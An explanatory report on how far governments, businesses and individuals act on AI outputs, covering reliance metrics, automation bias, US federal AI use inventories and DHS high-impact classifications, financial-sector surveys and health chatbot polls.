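# How far governments, businesses and individuals act on AI outputs, and what happens when no one checks them

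## What it means to act on an AI output, and how reliance is measured

Public bodies, companies and individuals increasingly consult AI outputs when making decisions. An AI output is a score, classification, answer, draft or action that an AI system returns for someone to use. Welfare offices use these outputs to decide who qualifies for benefits, lenders to approve credit, employers to sort job applicants, and hospitals to help with diagnosis. Some of these settings have human review, meaning that a person examines the output before it takes effect and has the power to change it. In others, nobody examines the output, or someone does but approves everything. The results depend on how often people follow wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones, both of which are hard to measure.

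### One risk score, four arrangements

The child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, takes calls from people who suspect that a parent is neglecting a child. For each report, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether the county should investigate ("screen in") or take the report no further ("screen out"). Since August 2016, they have had a risk score to help them decide. The score comes from a statistical model, the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and estimates how likely harm is in each case.

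The score informs the screener's decision on many calls and sets a default on others. On many calls, the screener sees a number, weighs it against what the caller said, and decides. Allegheny County (2024) describes different rules for the ends of the scale. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to screen-in. If the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least seven, the software sets the decision to screen-out. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do.

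Two other arrangements would need only small changes to the software. The screen could show a proposed investigation for a supervisor to approve, which would make the output a recommendation. Or the county could open an investigation for every report that scores 18 or more, with no person judging the individual case, which would be an automated decision.

The four are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person receiving the output does nothing. A bare score leaves the decision unmade, a recommendation lapses or sits in a queue, and a default takes effect. An automated decision has no person in that role. People often describe both recommendations and defaults as having a "human in the loop", meaning that someone must approve each output or can stop it, but the phrase doesn't specify how well that person checks.

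That gap matters because an arrangement can be one thing on paper and another in use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for how EU institutions handle personal data, takes up the problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS argues, the process is in effect automated, whatever the organisation calls it; some writers use the word "quasi-automation". Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, gave its officers in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. The officers kept the final say and in practice frequently followed the tool. Where operators lean heavily on recommendations, the EDPS would have organisations presume that the system is running on its own and build their safeguards accordingly. (What the law counts as an automated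 decision is a separate matter.)

The drift towards automation is not inevitable, though. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), between December 2016 and November 2018 staff followed the software on 61% of the reports it had marked for automatic screen-in and overrode it on the other 39%. Nobody could have predicted those rates from the design of the screen, so reliance has to be measured by counting staff decisions.

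### From having a tool to following it

Adoption is the easiest thing to count, because it only requires knowing whether an organisation has bought or built a system, or whether a person has an account. It is also the least direct measure of reliance, since people may not use a tool they have.

Consultation comes closer, since it means that a person looked at the output for the case in hand. Researchers cannot take this for granted even in a laboratory. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) had people judge factual claims with the help of an AI verdict and the documents behind it. In the first trial sessions, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. Their answers would still have matched the AI's much of the time, so counting matches would have recorded reliance on a verdict they had barely looked at. The researchers therefore asked participants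 to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, instead of between "true" and "false".

The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that people follow. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes the two main ways researchers count acceptance. The agreement fraction is how often the final decision matches the AI's advice. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer after seeing that advice. Agreement can be high even when the advice has had no influence. A screener who would have investigated nine of ten reports anyway will agree with nine of ten recommendations to investigate, even without seeing them.

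Many experimenters ask participants for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and then let them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ reveal anything about reliance. These cases have four possible outcomes. If the person was right and the AI wrong, she can keep her answer or switch to the AI's. If she was wrong and the AI right, she can accept the correction or reject it.

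Where nobody recorded a first answer, researchers can estimate one from a comparison group, a method that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes. Suppose 40% of people working without AI disagree with its advice on a case, but only 10% of people who see the advice do. Disagreement has fallen by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, which gives an acceptance rate of 75% for that case. The estimate is rougher than direct observation, because people who move away from the advice cancel out people who move towards it.

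The answer-first method may itself reduce the reliance it is meant to measure, because making people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's is a known technique for reducing uncritical acceptance, called "cognitive forcing". Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used this method, and that 20 of the 22 tested novices. A caseworker who sees the score and the file at the same time may well defer more than these experiments suggest.

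The measure closest to reliance compares how often people accept correct outputs with how often they accept incorrect ones. *Overreliance* is following an AI output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one when it is right. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude. Someone can distrust a system but follow it because they have a backlog of work, or trust it and still check every line.

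Researchers disagree over what counts as overreliance. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and she keeps it. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed define this as overreliance because she ended up following bad advice. Another ten use measures that exclude this case because the AI didn't change her answer. Two studies can therefore report different rates of overreliance for people who behaved the same way.

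### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists have a name for each way of going wrong, and the two names come from separate lines of research.

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, formally define *automation bias* as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's suggestion or instruction that nobody has checked or that other evidence contradicts. The idea came out of aviation, and researchers later documented it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

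In an early experiment, people using an automated aid both missed events it failed to report and followed its wrong instructions. For *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and they had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no alert for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student followed none.

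Overrating the aid does not explain this, since the students guessed on average that it was about 81% reliable in alerting them, when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with similarly mixed results, in which correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

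*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice, especially after seeing it make a mistake, even when the machine is more accurate than a person. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and concluded that statistical formulas beat human judges. A later analysis of 136 studies found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. People still preferred human judges, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why in *Algorithm Aversion*.

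In the first of five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well business school students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out, some made forecasts themselves, and some did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay over ten further rounds. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own, yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. The pattern held in a task about airline traffic, when the model made about half the error of the humans, and when people chose between the model and a stranger. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who watched both forecasters saw the model do better, but as a group, those who watched both were among the least likely to choose it.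 Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing humans make larger mistakes mostly did not lower their confidence in humans.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), by the same three researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Some experiments find the reverse of aversion, "algorithm appreciation", in which people give more weight to advice from a machine than from a person. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), by Lu, Wang and Yin, notes that aversion and appreciation occur in different contexts.

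The classic experiments on automation bias and algorithm aversion measured different things, although the two effects look like opposites. Skitka counted what people did at each event with an aid already running. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants make a single choice of forecaster for every round, which is closer to adopting a tool than to accepting a particular output. One hospital department could refuse a diagnostic tool after a notorious mistake while another approved the tool's every suggestion, and both departments' behaviour would be consistent with both lines of research.

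### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing by itself

If officials follow 96% of a tool's recommendations, they may be approving them without checking, or the tool may be very good. The 96% figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

Take a yes-or-no decision with a right answer. Let p be the tool's accuracy, a the acceptance rate when the tool is right, and w the acceptance rate when it is wrong. A decision comes out right in two ways. The tool is right and the person accepts, which happens in a share p·a of cases. Or the tool is wrong and the person rejects its answer, and since there are only two answers, rejecting the wrong one gives the right one. That happens in a share (1−p)(1−w). So

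final accuracy = p·a + (1−p)(1−w).

Without any review, accuracy would be p. Review improves on the tool only if the errors it catches outnumber the good outputs it spoils:

(1−p)(1−w) > p(1−a).

If the tool is right 90% of the time, a reviewer of 1,000 cases will see 900 correct outputs that they could wrongly override and 100 incorrect ones that they could catch.

| a | w | Outputs accepted | Good outputs spoiled, per 1,000 | Errors caught, per 1,000 | Final accuracy |
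|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 96.2% | 18 | 20 | 90.2% |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 93.2% | 18 | 50 | 93.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 89.0% | 90 | 20 | 83.0% |

Review improves on the tool's own results only when more than half of all overrides are correct. The reviewers in the top row accept nearly every output and miss four in five errors, but 20 of their 38 overrides are correct, so their results are slightly better than the tool's. The reviewers in the bottom row look more independent because they override one case in nine. They catch the same number of errors, but only 20 of their 110 overrides are correct, so they do far more damage by rejecting outputs that were right.

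The condition also gets harder to meet as tools improve. Rearranged, it requires (1−w)/(1−a) to exceed p/(1−p). If a tool is right 90% of the time, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one, and if it is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who helps with a mediocre tool can therefore do harm with a good one, even if they reject right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before.

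Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, make the same point by looking at the extremes. If an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third they reject.

Rules of thumb based on the acceptance rate are therefore unreliable. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that there is no agreed normal rate and lists several tests for excessive reliance. One test, whether people accept outputs more often than the system is right, flags the top row of the table (96.2% acceptance against 90% accuracy) but not the bottom row (89% acceptance), where the outcome is worst. Another, whether people accept wrong outputs more often than right ones, flags none of the three rows. It is better to report responses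 to correct and incorrect outputs separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends.

In Skitka's experiment, the aid gave correct guidance on 88 of the 100 events, so following it every time would have scored 88. Students who had the aid scored 88.67. They responded correctly to between five and six of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but wrongly to about five of the 88 on which it was right. They did clearly better than students who had no aid, but scored less than one event in a hundred higher than they would have by always following the aid.

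Whether human review appears to help depends on the benchmark, so a fair evaluation compares the person using the tool with both the person alone and the tool alone. According to *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people working with automation generally perform somewhere between the two. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, adds a more demanding benchmark, the accuracy possible if the person's own prediction and the AI's were combined in the best possible way.

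The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but for a child welfare office, a needless visit and a missed case of abuse are very different mistakes. It also assumes that somebody eventually learns the right answer. Often the outcome is visible only for the option chosen, as Jakubik and colleagues note. A lender finds out whether the people it lent to repay, but not whether the people it turned away would have. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, there may be no right answer. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing whether a model's recommendation stays the same when the prompt is repeated or reworded, or when the context changes. This is a useful measure of stability, but a stable recommendation can still be a bad one. Drafts are a further problem, because a person who keeps half of one has neither accepted nor overridden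 it.

These gaps determine what each kind of evidence can measure. Government registers and business surveys record adoption, and surveys of individuals record what people say they consult. Chat records show what people ask and what they receive, but seldom what they do afterwards. Controlled experiments can measure a and w directly because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong, but the participants are usually volunteers with little at stake. Field studies show how often officials accept or override outputs under real conditions and, where outcomes later become known, give some idea of whether the official or the AI was right. Appeal records reveal only the wrong decisions that someone contested. Court rulings, inquiries and incident reports can reconstruct in detail how a particular output took effect, but they cannot provide a rate because they don't cover the cases that went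 well.

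## Government registers and business surveys of AI use

Most evidence on how widely institutions use AI comes from the institutions themselves, through government agencies' entries in public registers and managers' answers to surveys. Some of these sources also record plans and safeguards, but they contain very little about how often staff follow an AI output.

The US federal government publishes one of the most detailed registers. Under a December 2020 executive order, which Congress later wrote into law, agencies must list their AI uses every year. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

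### What counts as one use

Agencies report to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for the rest of the government. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a "use case" as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to do its work. An entry can therefore describe a system that is not yet in use. Each entry should list one of four stages: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. "Retired" means the agency has dropped the use since the previous year's list.

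The definition takes no account of scale, so a program that one laboratory runs once a month and a chatbot that a whole department uses every day can each count as one entry. Agencies also interpret the definition differently. Valerie Wirtschafter's Brookings report *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cites federal employees who said that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as AI uses, occasionally more than once, while others had left them out.

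The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't file inventories, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively, unless a particular use is high-impact. The 20 uses include writing first drafts, summarising long reports, generating code and sorting email. The 3,611 entries therefore miss much of the everyday use of chatbots. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

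An empty inventory isn't good evidence that an agency has no AI. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026).

### Why growth is both 105% and about 70%

Government Executive reports that the number of entries grew 105% from 2024 to 2025, while FedScoop and Brookings report growth of about 70%. All three give a 2025 total of 3,611, but they use different totals for 2024. Government Executive uses 1,757. Brookings doesn't give its 2024 total, but it reports that the five agencies with the most entries had 1,103, or 51.7% of the total, which implies about 2,133 entries in 2024 and a rise of 69%.

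The lower baseline is probably an early count. The *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, on a federal website, has a 2024 file that is current only to December 16 of that year, and a fuller version seems to have followed. If so, 69% is the better growth figure, because the 105% includes 2024 use cases that were reported late.

Even the 69% increase overstates the growth in AI use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it started listing research and development projects that it used to leave out. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much. The increase is about 51% if NASA is excluded from both years. That figure could still include changes in reporting at other agencies, such as the Department of Energy. The department's entries rose by 330%, and its count had also jumped in 2023 after a clarification of what counted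 as research.

Only 1,040 of the 3,611 entries (29%) describe systems in operation, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tallies OMB's data file. Another 1,479 are in pre-deployment, 440 are pilots, 314 are retired and 338 have no stage given. The other published analyses of the file are consistent with these figures. Brookings found that nearly 60% of entries with a known stage were pilots or in pre-deployment, and FedScoop found that about 9% were retired.

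Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, say the list represents "a transfer of decision processes from human to machine on a massive scale". But two of their most striking examples are still in development: a Bureau of Prisons system to predict misconduct by new inmates, and a Department of Veterans Affairs system to assess suicide risk during calls to its crisis line. The entries for systems already in use rarely contain enough detail to tell whether the machine decides anything. Sanders and Schneier themselves complain that a typical description is one sentence long.

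### High-impact uses and their safeguards

OMB requires more information about AI that could do serious harm. Its April 2025 memorandum on federal AI classes a use as *high-impact* when the output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding whether someone can keep a benefit. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must explain why in writing.

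Agencies must test a high-impact system before deploying it, assess its likely effects, get a review from someone who didn't work on its development, and monitor it after deployment. They must also train its operators and, where appropriate, give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements and were supposed to stop using any system that still fell short. Small, temporary pilots are exempt.

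The 2025 inventory has 445 high-impact entries, or 12% of the total. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of them, the Department of Justice for 114, the Department of Homeland Security for 55 and the Department of Energy for 29. The Department of Health and Human Services has the most entries of any agency, 447, but labels only two high-impact. The label also covers systems that aren't running. Veterans Affairs had deployed only 90 of its high-impact uses by April, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some of those 90 help clinicians review colonoscopy and breast exam results.

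AI Analytics sorted what agencies wrote about safeguards for the 445 entries:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
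| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

Only 16 of the 445 entries report an established way to appeal, or one in eight of the 128 that give any answer about appeals. The second figure is fairer because OMB requires answers only for fully deployed high-impact systems, which many of the 445 are not. A Brookings analysis is more damaging because it covers only systems already in use. It found that more than 85% of the high-impact ones lacked some of the required information, counting "in progress" as missing.

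An agency may have a safeguard in place even if its answer is missing. Veterans Affairs told FedScoop that it had met the requirements, and in April it posted an inventory with the safeguard fields filled in for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. No safeguard in the table has more than 47 entries marked as established, so OMB's combined file probably doesn't include most of the department's answers.

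An agency's assurance does not prove that a safeguard exists. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its updated inventory listed the monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. Other agencies removed systems from the requirements by reclassifying them as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Those changes may have been justified, but they show why the number of high-impact uses is a poor measure of how much risk the government is taking.

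### When a person reviews the output

The most contested reclassifications are at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which handles border control, immigration enforcement and airport security. In its 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, DHS labelled 51 active uses high-impact and 108 not high-impact. It put another 46 in a third category, "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The whole government has 110 entries in that category. For most of its 46, DHS argued that the AI supported a decision but was not a principal basis for it.

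One of these tools is Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), which Palantir supplies to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A language model extracts addresses from documents such as criminal records and warrants. ICE officers then review the leads, decide which to pursue, and share them to coordinate operations. DHS says in its *AI Use Case Inventory* that this use is not high-impact because the AI only extracts and tidies up addresses, and because officers check its output before they act.

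The first reason is legitimate under OMB's rules, because OMB accepts that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the final decision. The second reason is weaker, because OMB states in the same memorandum that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Human review supports DHS's case only if officers reach their decisions on other grounds, which the existence of a review step can't establish.

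Froude (2026), a research analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the department's reasoning fails even when officers are conscientious. She points out that a system has already chosen what to include and ignore before an officer sees anything, and that the officer can't unsee the result. Her main example is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects what is probably a person. DHS doesn't class the tower as high-impact because, it says, the tower only tells agents when something it has learned to recognise is in view. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

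Her argument is strongest on who gets attention. An agent who looks at the tower's image can dismiss a false alert caused by a deer, but can't review a person who triggered no alert. In the terms used for automation bias, the agent can avoid errors of commission but not errors of omission. Even when an alert is accurate and a human confirms it, it is still the reason agents approach one person and not another. With ELITE, an officer can compare an extracted address with the original warrant to catch a misreading, but that check won't reveal that the person moved out two years ago or that the software missed a better lead.

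DHS classifies Mobile Fortify as high-impact, so Froude overstates the case in saying that the department has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools that way. The app compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records to check who they are. ICE had been using it since May 2025, but the January inventory showed an unfinished impact assessment, no suitable fail-safe and no way for people to appeal.

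Part of the disagreement comes from OMB's wording. In a piece on an earlier DHS inventory, Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the predominant one. On that reading, a decision can have several principal bases, and an alert that sends agents to a particular place would surely be one. DHS's branches read the wording differently. According to Brookings, ICE removed uses from the high-impact class when the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis. Two offices at the Department of Justice gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool, a risk score for reoffending called PATTERN.

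Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would close the gap, but it would also cover tools that only summarise a case file, so agencies would need to assess far more systems, including many that pose little risk.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those previously labelled as affecting rights or safety now had the new high-impact label. Agencies downgraded 32, more than half of them because they judged that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice, and the downgraded uses included software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. FedScoop reports that Health and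 Human Services downgraded a tool that tracks separated migrant families on similar reasoning, saying that it only extracts data from scanned notices.

OMB's form has no field for the two figures that would help most: how often officers reject the leads they review, and how often the leads they accept turn out to be wrong. It covers whether operators have had training and whether there is a fail-safe, but not how many cases a system handles or how often staff override it. Allegheny County, by contrast, counted how often its staff overrode the software. Without a similar count, neither DHS nor its critics can show whether its reviewers exercise independent judgement.

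DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had filled in most of the safeguard information for high-impact uses. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published earlier. ICE changed a licence plate reader from deployed back to pilot, which can exempt it from the requirements, and also erased its safeguard fields. The update also showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory listed it as pre-deployment.

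ICE retired its "Hurricane Score" in the same update. It had used the tool since February 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The public cannot tell from the tool's entry how many people officers treated differently because of it.

### Registers elsewhere

Canada launched a public register of federal AI uses in 2025. Sanders and Schneier consider Canada's approach more rigorous than the American one, mainly because of a separate, older directive on automated systems used to make administrative decisions about people. The directive requires departments to start scoring a system's risk, explaining its risks and benefits in detail and consulting certain stakeholders as soon as they conceive of the system. American agencies must do comparable work only after deciding that the AI is a principal basis for something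 important.

According to Sanders and Schneier, France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires authorities to tell people when they have automated an administrative decision about them. Those people can appeal to a human reviewer, and anyone can request the algorithm through a public records request. These rules produce evidence that an inventory can't, because people learn that an algorithm played a part in their own case and, if enough of them appeal, the results give some indication of how often the system gets things wrong. But the rules apply to automated decisions, so an authority can argue, much as it could under the American rules, that an official made the decision and the algorithm only helped.

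### What managers report about their companies

Companies have no general duty to publish an inventory like the federal one, so the evidence on business comes mostly from surveys. One of the best known is the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people between May 4 and June 8. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. A company counts even if only one team uses AI regularly. McKinsey has changed its definition of AI use several times since 2017, so its long-run growth figures don't measure the same thing throughout.

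The respondents are not typical workers. Among those who used AI in their own jobs and gave their job level, 44% were top executives and 28% were executives or senior managers. More than a third of respondents with a known company size worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. Senior people know what their company has bought and announced, but are less likely to know whether a claims handler reads an AI summary before acting on it.

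The clearest change since 2025 concerns AI agents, which the survey defines as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a task autonomously. In large organisations, 40% of respondents said their company was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller ones the figure stayed at 22%. "Scaling" is a stage of adoption beyond experiments and pilots, and it doesn't reveal whether a person approves an agent's actions. (What agents do once companies deploy them is a separate question.)

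Half of the survey's respondents who used AI at work said it helped them make better decisions, and 80% said it made them more productive, but nobody checked the decisions. People can be poor judges of whether AI improves their decisions, and the students in Skitka's flight simulator misjudged even how reliable their automated aid was. Only 37% of the survey's respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI. That figure doesn't measure decision quality either, because good decisions about small matters may never have a visible effect on profits.

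McKinsey's survey asked whether the organisation had determined how and when a model's outputs need a human in the loop, for example to check their accuracy. "High performers" were more likely than other respondents to say yes. McKinsey uses that term for the 6% of respondents, only 92 people, who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and describe its value as significant. The survey can't show whether human checking raises the profit from AI, because these companies also spend more on AI, redesign more of their work around it and have more committed leaders. Employees also may not check outputs even where their company has decided when they should.

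In 2025, 32% of the survey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year. A year later, only 14% said it had. This gap is a reason to be careful with answers about what companies will do with AI, and perhaps also with the 1,479 federal entries still in pre-deployment.

### Automated decisions in finance

Financial regulators have asked more directly whether people or AI systems make decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% used AI, up from 58% in the 2022 survey. The firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of these, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve people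 in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all AI uses were fully autonomous.

The figures are two years old and predate the recent spread of agents, so they are better evidence of past use than of current use. "Some degree" of automation includes systems that leave part of the decision to staff, so the 55% is not the share of decisions that took effect without a person judging the case.

The 2% figure is equally hard to interpret, because it is a share of uses, not decisions. Suppose a bank has 50 AI systems, and one of them blocks suspicious card payments without human approval. Only 2% of the bank's uses are fully autonomous, but that one system might make millions of decisions a year while the other 49 draft reports and sort documents. The firms rated 62% of their uses as low in materiality and 16% as high, but a count of uses still doesn't measure how many customers received an automated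 decision.

Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, mainly because they relied on models from outside suppliers, while 34% claimed a complete understanding. Employees reviewing outputs from a model they don't understand can still catch errors if they have other information about the case, but they will find it harder to predict where the model is likely to fail.

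A newer and broader survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covers 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions: 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Among the fintechs and traditional institutions, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached an advanced stage. The advanced share was 47% for fintechs and 30% for traditional institutions. Fintechs make up 58% of these firms, so a survey with more ordinary banks and insurers would probably have found less adoption.

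The Cambridge survey also found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI. This is far higher than McKinsey's figures for agents, mostly because the Cambridge definition of adoption includes pilots. In the Cambridge survey, 29% of firms were only running pilots and 23% were at later stages, close to the 22% of smaller organisations in McKinsey's survey that were scaling agents.

Of the financial firms, 55% named loss of human oversight as a major risk. Traditional institutions were more likely to be worried about it than regulators (60% compared with 42%). The Cambridge researchers see the problem most clearly in software engineering, the industry's most mature use of AI, which 42% of firms had fully deployed. They argue that AI now produces so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective. The worry is plausible and comes from people well placed to notice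 the problem, but measuring it would require counting how much AI-written code goes into use without anyone reading it.

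## What individuals report and what chat records show

Individuals don't file inventories of their AI use, so the evidence comes from surveys and from the conversations that AI companies store. Pollsters can ask people what they did after a conversation, but the answers depend on memory and on the wording of the question.

### Asking about health, and skipping the doctor

The best surveys are about health, including four recent American ones. The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults between October and December 2025, and Raynes and Maese reported the results in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. KFF, a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults for a March report (KFF, 2026) and another 2,480 for a June report (KFF, 2026). Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, published in August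 2026, covers 3,488 adults. The surveys' percentages are often shares of different groups, even when they look alike.

| What people said | Share | Of whom | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used AI for health information or advice | 25% | All adults | Raynes and Maese |
| Did so in the past year | 32% | All adults | KFF, March |
| Do so at least monthly | 29% | All adults | KFF, June |
| Use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% | All adults | Pew Research Center |
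| Used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek care for a physical problem | 16% | All adults | KFF, March |
| Use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% | All adults | Pew Research Center |
| Use AI for research before seeing a doctor | 59% | People who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Raynes and Maese |
| Use AI for research after seeing a doctor | 56% | People who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Raynes and Maese |
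| Later saw a doctor or other provider | 58% | People who asked AI about physical health in the past year | KFF, March |
| Later saw a mental health professional | 42% | People who asked AI about mental health in the past year | KFF, March |
| Skipped a visit because of what the AI told them | 14% | People who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Raynes and Maese |

About a third of American adults ask AI about their health. KFF found that the share who do so at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, while the other 71% do so only occasionally or never. Two estimates put the share of people who use AI to help decide whether to see a doctor at 15% and 16%. They are close despite different samples and slightly different questions, which makes both more believable. The 15% would be much higher as a share of chatbot users. Pew Research Center put the question only to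 them, and 29% said yes.

Many people use AI alongside a doctor. Pew Research Center found that 22% of all adults say they use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 20% to understand lab results. They can compare the chatbot's answer with a professional's opinion, which gives them some chance of noticing a bad answer, while people who ask a chatbot instead of a doctor have less to check it against.

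The number of people in that position is harder to estimate. In KFF's March poll, reported in the press release *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 42% of those who asked about physical health didn't see a professional afterwards, and nor did 58% of those who asked about mental health. But many of these people had no need to see one. In the Gallup survey, 59% of recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise, and few such questions need a doctor. KFF suggests in its June report that few people verify what AI tells them, but its figures on checking come from people who get health information from social media.

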